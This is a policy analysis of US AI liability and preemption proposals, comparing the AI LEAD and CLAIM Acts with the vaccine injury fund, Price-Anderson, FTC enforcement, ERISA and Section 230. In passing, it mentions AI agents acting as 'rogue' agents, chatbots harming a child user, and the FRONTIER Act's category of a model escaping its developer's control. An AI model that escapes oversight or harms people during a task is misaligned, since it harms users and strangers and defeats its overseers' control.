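| | Sets a duty | Pays victims | Access to a court | Brings out information | Injured people can start a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025 bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through discovery | Yes |
| CLAIM Act (2026 draft) | Developers pay even if they were careful | Yes, for harm by AI agents | Yes | Through discovery | Yes |
| Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | Mostly leaves this to regulators | Yes, with limits | A special federal program first, then limited lawsuits | Little about manufacturers | Yes |
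| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Yes | Yes, up to a cap | Yes | Through discovery | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission enforcement | Yes | Sometimes, mainly refunds | No | Yes, but often in confidence | No |
| Audits, incident reports and power to block a model | Yes, for the developers covered | No | No | Yes, often before anyone is hurt | No |

### The AI LEAD Act

The closest match is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would make developers liable for harm from careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. It would also make them strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. The bill covers AI systems in general, so families would no longer have to persuade a court that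 a chatbot is a product.

Several provisions would help the parents in the chatbot case. A developer would not have to warn users about an obvious danger, but courts would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18. If the chatbot violated an applicable safety statute, which probably includes California's SB 243, the court would treat it as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. Compliance would count in the developer's favor but would not end the case, whereas federal approval was enough to defeat the claims in *Riegel* and *Durnell*.

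Individuals could sue in federal court for damages and legal fees, alone or as a class, and so could federal and state attorneys general. Individuals would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The law would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the injury happened before then.

The bill would also stop developers from using terms of service to waive users' rights or close off a forum for their claims, which seems to cover forced arbitration. It would ban similar terms in developers' contracts with the businesses that deploy their systems. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, says developers routinely use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. If a developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach,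 the victim could collect from the business that deployed its system.

The drafting is careless in places. The bill's list of who can sue includes individuals but not businesses, although the section on developers' duties refers to harm to a "business or consumer." The hospital that suffered an AI-assisted break-in might therefore have no federal claim. The rule on shared fault is also confusing, because it uses the phrase "joint and several liability" but applies it only to the portion of harm that each company's own conduct caused. If a developer is 60% responsible for a $1 million injury and a bankrupt app company is 40% responsible, the victim might get only $600,000, while under ordinary joint and several liability the developer would pay the whole $1 million.

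Another difficulty is that, under the bill, courts would judge a product as it was at the time of sale or distribution, and judge warnings by what the developer should have foreseen when the product left its control. These tests suit a lawnmower better than a chatbot running on the developer's servers, because the chatbot never leaves the developer's control and the developer may change it every week.

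Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objects that the bill's findings refer to harm from chatbots even though no court had yet held a developer liable for it. That is a fair criticism of the findings, but Congress can decide who should be able to sue before anyone has won a case. Much of the bill is fairly conventional. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* (Leake & Andersson) traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators.

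The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states provide stronger protection. This is good for injured people but gives companies little uniformity. Congress could provide more uniformity by making the federal claim exclusive, as it did for railroad workers in 1908. The parents would lose their state claim but have a federal one of similar value, and federal judges would develop a single body of law. Juries would still disagree about what reasonable care requires, but they would apply one legal test instead of fifty. The drafting of the federal claim would matter much more, because the hospital could no longer fall back on state claims and might have no claim at all.

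Congress has not passed the bill, which went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so another senator would have to take over as its lead sponsor.

### The CLAIM Act

The Trump administration has its own reason to preserve injury claims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Most of those laws are state laws, so if Congress preempted them, the administration would lose what it proposes to rely on instead of regulation.

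Existing law may not be enough for AI agents. Courts have not settled whether an agent's developer or the business that deploys it should pay for the harm it does. Gabriel Weil thinks there may be nobody to hold liable today when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts applying current law will readily impose strict liability on AI makers, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

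The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a House draft from October 2026, is an attempt to fill this gap. Its sponsor is Representative Lori Trahan, who is also behind the FRONTIER Act. The CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make lawsuits easier for third parties. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would demand less of developers, making them liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

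Like the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, Trahan's draft would help a stranger whose identity an AI agent had stolen. It would probably do less for the parents of the boy who was harmed as the user of a chatbot. So it would be a poor justification for preempting state claims over chatbots, even though it is stricter than most state law on the harms it covers.

### A no-fault fund with limited lawsuits

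Congress chose a different kind of replacement for injuries from childhood vaccines. By the mid-1980s, people were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and two of its three American makers had left the market. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sent these claims to a federal program. An injured person files a petition against the government in the US Court of Federal Claims, where a special master decides it. The petitioner does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it.

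A vaccine tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented pays for the awards. They cover medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death. The program can also pay the lawyers of people who lose, if their claim had a reasonable basis. It has awarded more than $5 billion.

The $250,000 limits date from 1986, and inflation has reduced their value by about two-thirds. The Act set a target of 240 days for a decision, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims had taken several years. People whose injuries are not on the table must prove causation against government lawyers, a process that can be much like the litigation the program was meant to avoid.

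Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a vaccination in 1992. The government removed her condition from the table a month before her parents filed their petition. The special master denied their claim but awarded them $126,800 for legal costs. They then sued the manufacturer over the vaccine's design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act barred all claims over defective design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept improving their designs.

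A fund works best when an injury is easy to recognize and to link to a product, which many AI injuries are not. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and a growing number of them will have used a chatbot. A fund that presumed causation would pay for many deaths that no chatbot caused. Without that presumption, families would have to argue over chat logs, as they now do in court.

Like a flat insurance premium, the tax also gives manufacturers little reason to be careful. This is less of a problem for vaccines than it would be for chatbots, because only vaccines need federal approval. A fund for AI injuries could charge developers according to their own record of harm, but it would need enough claims to establish that record.

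### A cap with compulsory insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 lets people sue over nuclear accidents but limits what the industry can owe. The operator of each large reactor must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what further help victims need.

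Victims sue under rules that come mostly from state law, although several appeals courts have held that federal radiation limits define the operator's duty. In the most serious accidents, operators give up some defenses, including that they were not careless. The insurance also covers suppliers, so victims can be paid without first working out which company was at fault. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers quickly paid the living expenses of families who had left their homes.

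A similar arrangement could help victims of an AI catastrophe. Suppose six frontier developers each had to carry $2 billion of insurance and contribute up to $10 billion more if any of them caused a disaster. The insurance of the developer at fault and the contributions from all six would total $62 billion. In the $400 billion catastrophe, victims would get about 15 cents on the dollar, instead of the 10 cents they could collect from a single developer with $40 billion. They would gain far more if the developer at fault were a small company with almost no money. Each developer would also have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety practices.

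The cap makes the arrangement attractive to developers, but how much compensation victims lose to it depends on which developer causes the accident. A developer worth $500 billion could have paid for the whole catastrophe, so capping the total at $62 billion would take away most of the victims' compensation. Congress could require the insurance and the shared contributions without the cap, though developers would have less reason to support such a law. The cap would not affect the boy's parents, because their claim would be far below it.

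### Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI is a useful test of whether enforcement by officials could replace private lawsuits. The commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

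The inquiry is a powerful way to get information because the commission, unlike a private plaintiff, can demand documents before it accuses anyone. But the commission generally keeps what it learns confidential unless it brings a case, so an injured family may never see evidence that would help them.

Compensation is the main weakness. If the commission found that a company had misled parents about its safeguards, it could order the company to stop. Recovering money would be harder, because in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously took away the commission's main way of getting consumers refunds through federal court. The commission can still seek refunds and damages by a slower route, but it must typically first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The most likely payment to the boy's parents would be a refund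 of his subscription. At $20 a month, a year's refund would be $240, which would cover very little of a hospital bill.

Officials may also choose not to act, and an injured person generally cannot make them. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Washington is in gridlock. Clarkson profits from these suits, but his point is a good one, because a family and its lawyers can continue their lawsuit even if a new administration ends a federal investigation.

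The White House's new AI task force has asked more of companies than the commission has. After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, the task force told developers to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models, and warned them against delay. The statement may persuade some companies to pay victims. But as Eastland notes, the task force did not specify the consequences it threatened, and victims cannot enforce the statement in court.

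### Prevention without payment

Most of the federal proposals on frontier AI, including the June draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, try to prevent harm through measures like audits and incident reports. Anthropic has circulated a bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

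These measures could work very well without ever compensating a victim. An auditor may find a flaw before release, an incident report may stop the same failure from happening again, and the government may block a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. But if the government allows a model that then hurts someone, these measures don't compensate that person. Any civil penalty normally goes to the government. A published audit might help the victim prove carelessness, but only if a court can still hear the claim.

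Some people would accept this, and they have a serious argument. Suppose that under lawsuits alone an industry causes 100 deaths a year, and half the families recover $2 million each. Under strict licensing with no lawsuits, it causes 20 deaths a year and no family recovers anything. Someone who did not know whether they would be a victim would surely choose licensing, because it saves 80 lives a year and no payment makes up for a death. The argument is strongest for catastrophes, where most victims could not collect much anyway.

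Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that gives companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This trade may also have a practical benefit, because in principle a company that cannot be sued over what it reveals has less reason to hide its problems.

But licensing saves the 80 lives whether or not the remaining families can sue. Paying all 20 of them would cost $40 million a year, which a large industry could easily afford. Congress would have to give up compensation only if lawsuits undermined prevention, for instance by discouraging companies from reporting what they find. It could address that problem more narrowly by keeping safety reports out of evidence while letting families prove their case in other ways.

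The preventive measures also have to address the injury in question. A developer could pass every audit for catastrophic risk and still sell a companion chatbot with no age check.

### Matching preemption to federal policy

Bullock proposes that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that comes with it. If Congress protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required frontier developers to be transparent, it could preempt state laws on those two subjects, including the relevant parts of California's SB 53. A broader federal system could justify broader preemption, but federal rules on frontier safety would not justify preempting state laws on self-driving cars.

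Bullock praises a proposal by Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, for defining the state laws it would preempt. The proposal would require transparency from developers and, in return, preempt state laws in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Bullock thinks the mental health category is too broad and takes no position on whether the trade is good. The trade looks poor by Bullock's own matching rule, because transparency about frontier models does little to address discriminatory software or a chatbot that acts as a therapist.

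The rule leaves companies facing a patchwork of state laws wherever Congress does nothing. Bullock accepts that some bad state laws may take effect, but expects those laws to strengthen the case for preempting them. His example is Colorado's AI Act, which built political support for federal preemption before it took effect.

Bullock was writing about regulation, but the rule extends naturally to lawsuits. A federal duty to test models would justify preempting state testing requirements, but it would justify preempting damages claims only if federal law also gave injured people a way to get comparable compensation. By this standard, the AI LEAD Act could support fairly broad preemption if Congress fixed its gaps, while the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers could support very little.

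### Sunsets and delayed preemption

Congress could also put a time limit on preemption. The June 2026 House draft would have preempted state laws for three years. Bullock argues that even three years might be too long. He was writing in November 2025, and three years earlier nobody outside OpenAI could use ChatGPT. He suggests that two years might be short enough for Congress and the states to keep learning from each other.

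An expiry date on preemption, or sunset, protects state regulation better than it protects injury claims. A state can enforce its safety statute again once the preemption ends, but a family may have run out of time to sue. Suppose Congress barred state claims from January 2027 to January 2030, and a boy in California died in March 2027. His parents would generally have two years to sue, so their deadline would pass in March 2029, ten months before the bar ended. Congress could prevent this by pausing the deadline during the bar and making clear that companies remain liable afterwards for what they did during those three years.

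Delayed preemption would avoid the gap by keeping state law in force until a federal replacement was ready. The car safety statute in *Geier* worked in much the same way, preempting a state standard only once a federal one was in effect. Bullock notes that Congress followed the same order with railroads and nuclear power. Delay also gives companies that want uniform rules a reason to help regulators finish them.

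An agency could issue a very weak rule just to trigger preemption, so Congress would have to write the rule's minimum contents into the statute. For injury claims, preemption should begin when a federal court claim or compensation fund becomes available, not when an agency adopts a safety standard. It should apply only to injuries after that date, so that a family whose child was hurt the day before would keep its state claim.

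## Where the comparison between ERISA and AI holds and where it fails

Few writers have applied ERISA to the debate over preempting state AI laws. George Dawson, a psychiatrist, comes close in a Real Psychiatry blog post, *What Does ERISA Say About AI Guardrails?* (2026). He was responding to a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot's advice caused a young man's fatal overdose. Dawson describes how ERISA protects managed care companies from negligence claims and asks whether AI will have the same "accountability gap." But he is mainly worried about software that gives medical advice without a doctor's duty to patients, and he does not discuss a federal override of state AI laws.

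Legal scholars have mostly chosen other comparisons. Bullock uses airplanes and electricity, while Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, uses telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy. These comparisons are useful for deciding who should regulate a technology, but ERISA is a better guide to what happens to injured people. Maher (2014), in *The Affordable Care Act, Remedy, and Litigation Reform*, argues that judges turned ERISA from a law that protected workers into one that restricted their lawsuits, and asks whether the same could happen to the Affordable Care Act. Asking this about AI preemption means drawing an inference across two separate areas of law, so the details of the comparison matter.

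| | ERISA | Federal AI proposals | Effect on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Self-funded plans were rare in 1974 and now cover most workers with employer coverage. | Drafts depend on current distinctions, such as the one between developing a model and using it. | Holds |
| Fixed terms | The list of remedies suited pensions better than medical care. | Definitions reflect the AI risks that people worry about in 2026. | Holds, but less if preemption is equally narrow |
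| Repair | Employers have defended preemption for decades. | Developers could do the same. | Holds, especially for scattered injuries |
| Other claims | Courts inferred that Congress had excluded them. | Several drafts expressly keep common-law claims. | Much weaker, but conflict preemption remains a danger |
| People affected | Members of benefit plans | Anyone, including strangers | Stronger |
| Duration | No end date | Three years in one draft, none in the FRONTIER Act | Weaker if preemption expires, but Congress could renew it |
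| Federal duties | Fiduciary duties that members can enforce | From none to extensive safety duties | Little change, because duties alone do not compensate anyone |

### Self-funded plans and the limits of foresight

According to Roosevelt Forward, about 6% of plans were self-funded in 1974. Self-funded plans now include about two-thirds of covered workers. Employers moved to these plans partly because a clause in ERISA shields them from state insurance law. The clause therefore came to affect many more people without Congress having to amend it.

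Companies benefit from fitting the terms of a preemption clause, so the clause can come to cover much more of an industry without another vote in Congress.

The Great American AI Act draft could have this effect. It would preempt state laws on developing AI models, including fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt an existing model. The clause looks narrow in 2026 because, as *Out of Control* notes, most companies that build AI products do not train their own models. But suppose a state prohibits companies from using therapy conversations to train AI models. As long as most therapy apps use another company's model without fine-tuning it, the law affects few app makers. If fine-tuning became cheap enough for every app maker to do it, the federal clause would override the state law for many more companies, and many more patients would lose its protection.

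The draft also says that development ends when a company deploys a model. Just Security points out that AI agents that adjust their own parameters while they work do not fit neatly into development and deployment phases. A court could decide that such an agent has already been deployed and that states may therefore regulate everything it learns afterwards. Or the court could treat each update as a new model with its own development phase, which would make preemption much broader.

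Listing the state laws at risk doesn't solve this problem. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) examined enacted laws that the 2025 moratorium might have voided in five areas, including children's online safety and harms from generative AI. Such a list helps judge a clause's immediate effect, but a similar list in 1974 could not have included the Texas managed care law that the Supreme Court considered in *Davila*.

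Bullock uses electricity to make a similar argument. In the 1880s, power plants had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current later let plants serve distant customers, states took over much of the regulation from 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935. Nobody could have worked out that division of authority when the first homes got electric light. Opinions about AI have changed much faster. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate in the three months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities.

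States cannot predict the future either, so an early state rule may be as mistaken as an early federal one. Injury claims require less foresight because courts decide them after the harm happens. The growth of self-funded plans is therefore a better argument for keeping those claims than for keeping every state AI statute.

### Definitions that may become outdated

ERISA's remedies fit unpaid pensions better than missed medical care, and Congress wrote them before insurers began the kind of advance review at issue in *Corcoran*.

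The FRONTIER Act could become outdated in a similar way. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Act limits catastrophic risk to three kinds of incident: a model helps someone develop or release certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a common drug and 60 patients die. The death toll is high enough, but the incident fits none of the three categories, so the Act's duties to assess and disclose catastrophic risks would not cover it.

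However, the bill is less dangerous than ERISA in this respect. It would bar new state disclosure duties only for catastrophic risks, so states could probably still make developers disclose the risk of dosing errors, and the patients' families could still sue. ERISA, by contrast, overrode state laws that "relate to" a benefit plan, whether or not ERISA itself dealt with the problem.

### Who would oppose a repair

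Business groups still strongly defend ERISA preemption. Mahoney and Sheaks (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warn that weakening it would put "all employer-provided benefits in jeopardy." This argument is politically effective because it gives workers a reason to fear a reform that might help them. Mahoney and Sheaks also say that both unions and employers originally wanted federal law to govern benefit plans.

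Opposition from business only partly explains Congress's inaction. According to Roosevelt Forward, Democrats focused the 2010 Affordable Care Act on expanding coverage instead of strengthening protections for people who already had it. Even supporters of ERISA preemption are still waiting for Congress to act. American Action Forum wants it to clarify how far preemption extends, because states and employers keep litigating the question.

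AI companies still have to persuade Congress to pass preemption, and Broadband Breakfast says their campaign has suffered "a run of setbacks." If Congress passed it, they would only have to prevent its repeal. Forty-one senators can usually block a repeal, and so can a president willing to veto it.

Bullock suggests that preemption could backfire on the industry. If states could do nothing while AI caused more and more harm, the public might demand much stricter federal rules than companies would otherwise have faced. Such a backlash seems plausible after a catastrophe. The Studebaker closure hurt thousands of workers at once and helped lead to ERISA. But health plans injure patients one at a time, and 50 years of these injuries have not persuaded Congress to restore patients' claims for damages. Harm to individual families from chatbots could also fail to persuade Congress to act.

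AI developers may find it harder than employers to frighten the public about reform. An employer can credibly threaten to drop its health plan, but a developer is unlikely to leave the American market to avoid paying for some injuries. The industry is also sometimes divided on liability. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, took opposite sides on the Illinois bill. These differences make a long deadlock less likely than it was under ERISA, but Congress would be unwise to rely on them.

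### Claims that the drafts expressly keep

The June 2026 draft expressly keeps common-law remedies, so a court could hardly infer from it that Congress meant to exclude state claims, as the Supreme Court inferred from ERISA in *Pilot Life*. This difference weakens the ERISA warning more than any other. If every federal AI bill contained a similar provision, ERISA would be a poor guide to what would happen to ordinary injury suits.

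The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, so a developer might argue, as in *Pilot Life*, that the Act's list of penalties excludes other remedies. The argument would probably fail. According to Trahan's office, the bill makes its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which federal officials can restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not say that its penalties replace private lawsuits, and the "exclusive means" wording suggests that the drafters would have said so if they had intended it. The bill also leaves generally applicable laws in place.

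Maher thinks judges read ERISA as they did largely because they worried about the cost of health care, saw no good alternative to employer coverage, and doubted that lawsuits did much good. Judges in AI cases could similarly worry about slowing down an important industry. It is hard to know how much such concerns influenced the ERISA decisions. The Court was unanimous in both *Pilot Life* and *Davila*, which suggests that the concerns did not appeal only to one side. If Maher is even partly right, Congress should state explicitly whether injury claims survive rather than leave judges to infer it.

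An express savings clause would not remove the danger of conflict preemption, as *Geier* showed. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private organizations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, one that a model's expected benefits outweigh. Suppose one organization approves a developer's safeguards, criminals then use the model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues. The developer could argue that a jury demanding stronger safeguards would upset the balance federal law had struck.

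The hospital would have good answers. A private assessor's approval is not a federal decision that stronger safeguards would be harmful, and *Williamson* shows that weighing costs against benefits does not by itself turn a federal standard into a ceiling. But the case could take years to resolve. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that neither the Act nor any assessment under it preempts a common-law claim, including by conflict preemption.

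A savings clause preserves only the claims that people already have. If a self-funded health plan uses AI to deny a warehouse worker's treatment, ERISA already bars her claim for damages, so an AI bill that kept all common-law claims would not help her unless it also amended ERISA.

### Members of a plan and strangers

ERISA limits the claims of people who get something in return. If uniform rules make health plans cheaper, workers as a group may receive some of the benefit through lower premiums or better coverage. It is debatable whether that is worth losing a claim for damages.

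A stranger injured by AI may receive no benefit from the product that hurt them. The critique of the 2025 moratorium on the Senate Commerce Committee's website gives the example of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle. The pedestrian's family did not choose the vehicle, agree to its terms of service or save money because its developer faced fewer lawsuits. For people like them, the case against preemption without replacement is stronger than it was for patients under ERISA.

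A patient harmed by medical AI may be a stranger to its developer and may not even know that software influenced her diagnosis. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which about two-thirds of physicians reported using AI, but federal agencies review only a fraction of the AI that affects care. If federal law barred the patient's claim against the developer, she might still have a malpractice claim against her doctor, but it could fail if relying on the software was reasonable. She could then be left without compensation for harm from a defect that neither she nor her doctor could have noticed.

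### When preemption expires

ERISA's preemption has no end date, so anyone who wants to restore state claims needs a new law. Under the June draft, preemption would end after three years unless its supporters passed a law to extend it. This is a major improvement, because gridlock in Congress would favor the states. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the expiry date would force Congress "to remain engaged" on the issue.

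The draft makes renewing the preemption more likely, though, because the transparency and auditing duties that DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes would expire with it. Safety advocates who opposed the preemption might then support renewing both to keep the audits. Congress could prevent this by making the duties permanent and letting only the preemption expire.

Congress might also renew preemption without much debate by adding it to a large must-pass bill. Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill in November 2025. Congress removed the provision, but a renewal might meet less resistance because companies and courts would already have adjusted to the law. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that has progressed furthest since the June draft, sets no expiry date for its preemption, so it does not differ from ERISA in this respect.

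### Federal duties without damages

ERISA lets plan members enforce its fiduciary duties, as some of the patients suing Cigna are trying to do, while the 2025 moratorium contained no federal duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as America's current "default governance mechanism" for frontier AI. A federal law that displaced tort liability without creating duties would remove that mechanism, so there may be no federal regulator ready to take over from the courts.

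The FRONTIER Act's duties are much more demanding than ERISA's, but injured people could not enforce them, so the duties do little to weaken the warning from ERISA. The lack of a private federal claim is acceptable as long as victims keep their state claims. If a later amendment removed those claims but kept the duties, the result would closely resemble ERISA, and would be worse in one way, because ERISA lets plan members sue to enforce it.

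### Section 230 as a rival comparison

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI preemption to a different precedent, Section 230, which shields websites from many claims over users' posts (*A New Section 230*, Carson, 2025). He argues that Section 230 let social media companies profit from addictive and harmful products, and that Congress could not fix the law once a powerful industry had grown up around it.

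Section 230 is in some ways a closer comparison to AI than ERISA is. It protects technology companies, limits the claims of strangers as well as customers, and did not give injured people a federal claim in return. Courts also read it broadly, as they did ERISA. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and sued the company for removing the posts too slowly after he complained. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim. The statute says a website is not the "publisher" of what its users write. The court could have read this to leave websites liable for posts they knew were harmful, as booksellers sometimes are for books.

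The history of Section 230 mostly supports Carson's point about repair. Congress did not create an exception for some sex trafficking claims until 2018. Courts have recently let some suits over the design of social media apps go ahead, including California's case against TikTok, but many families had no such option for more than two decades.

Carson is less convincing about elections. He blames Section 230 for the spread of political disinformation, but most false political claims do not give anyone a right to damages, and the First Amendment protects many of them. He was also writing about a bill he expected in September 2025. The draft that appeared the following June kept common-law claims, so it was much less like Section 230 than he had feared.

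Section 230 leaves the person who wrote a harmful post liable, at least in principle, but a chatbot's answer has no such author. If Congress gave developers the same immunity for what their chatbots write, the parents in the chatbot case would have nobody else to sue. Section 230 more closely matches the White House proposal to protect developers when someone uses their models to break the law. The criminal would remain liable but might be as hard to find as the person who posted Zeran's number.

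Defenders of Section 230 reply that immunity helped the internet grow. A website that receives a million posts a day cannot check each one for defamation. If it owed damages for every defamatory post it missed, it might delete anything that anyone complained about, or stop accepting posts. The court in *Zeran* gave a similar reason for its decision. This is a strong argument for protecting sites that host reviews, videos and discussions, though it is hard to say how much of the internet's growth was due to immunity. A comparison with Europe does not settle the question. European law gives websites less protection once they know about illegal content, and social media is popular there too, but many of the largest platforms in Europe are American companies that grew under Section 230.

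The argument is weaker for AI developers. They cannot check every answer in advance either, but they train the model that writes the answers, and they can test and change it. Chatbots also became popular without a special immunity. Few developers have yet had to pay a large verdict, though, so nobody knows how they would react to one. That uncertainty may be a reason to consider limits on damages, but it does not justify complete immunity before courts have decided the first cases.

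Immunity modeled on Section 230 could also discourage safety work. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, a 2023 paper, points out that companies may lose their immunity if they intervene to improve their models, but may keep it if they ignore harmful output. A developer that only passes on text from other websites can say that someone else wrote it. Training a model to avoid dangerous advice does more to shape its answers, which weakens the developer's claim to immunity. Congress passed Section 230 partly to protect websites that tried to remove harmful posts, so copying it for AI could defeat one of the law's purposes.
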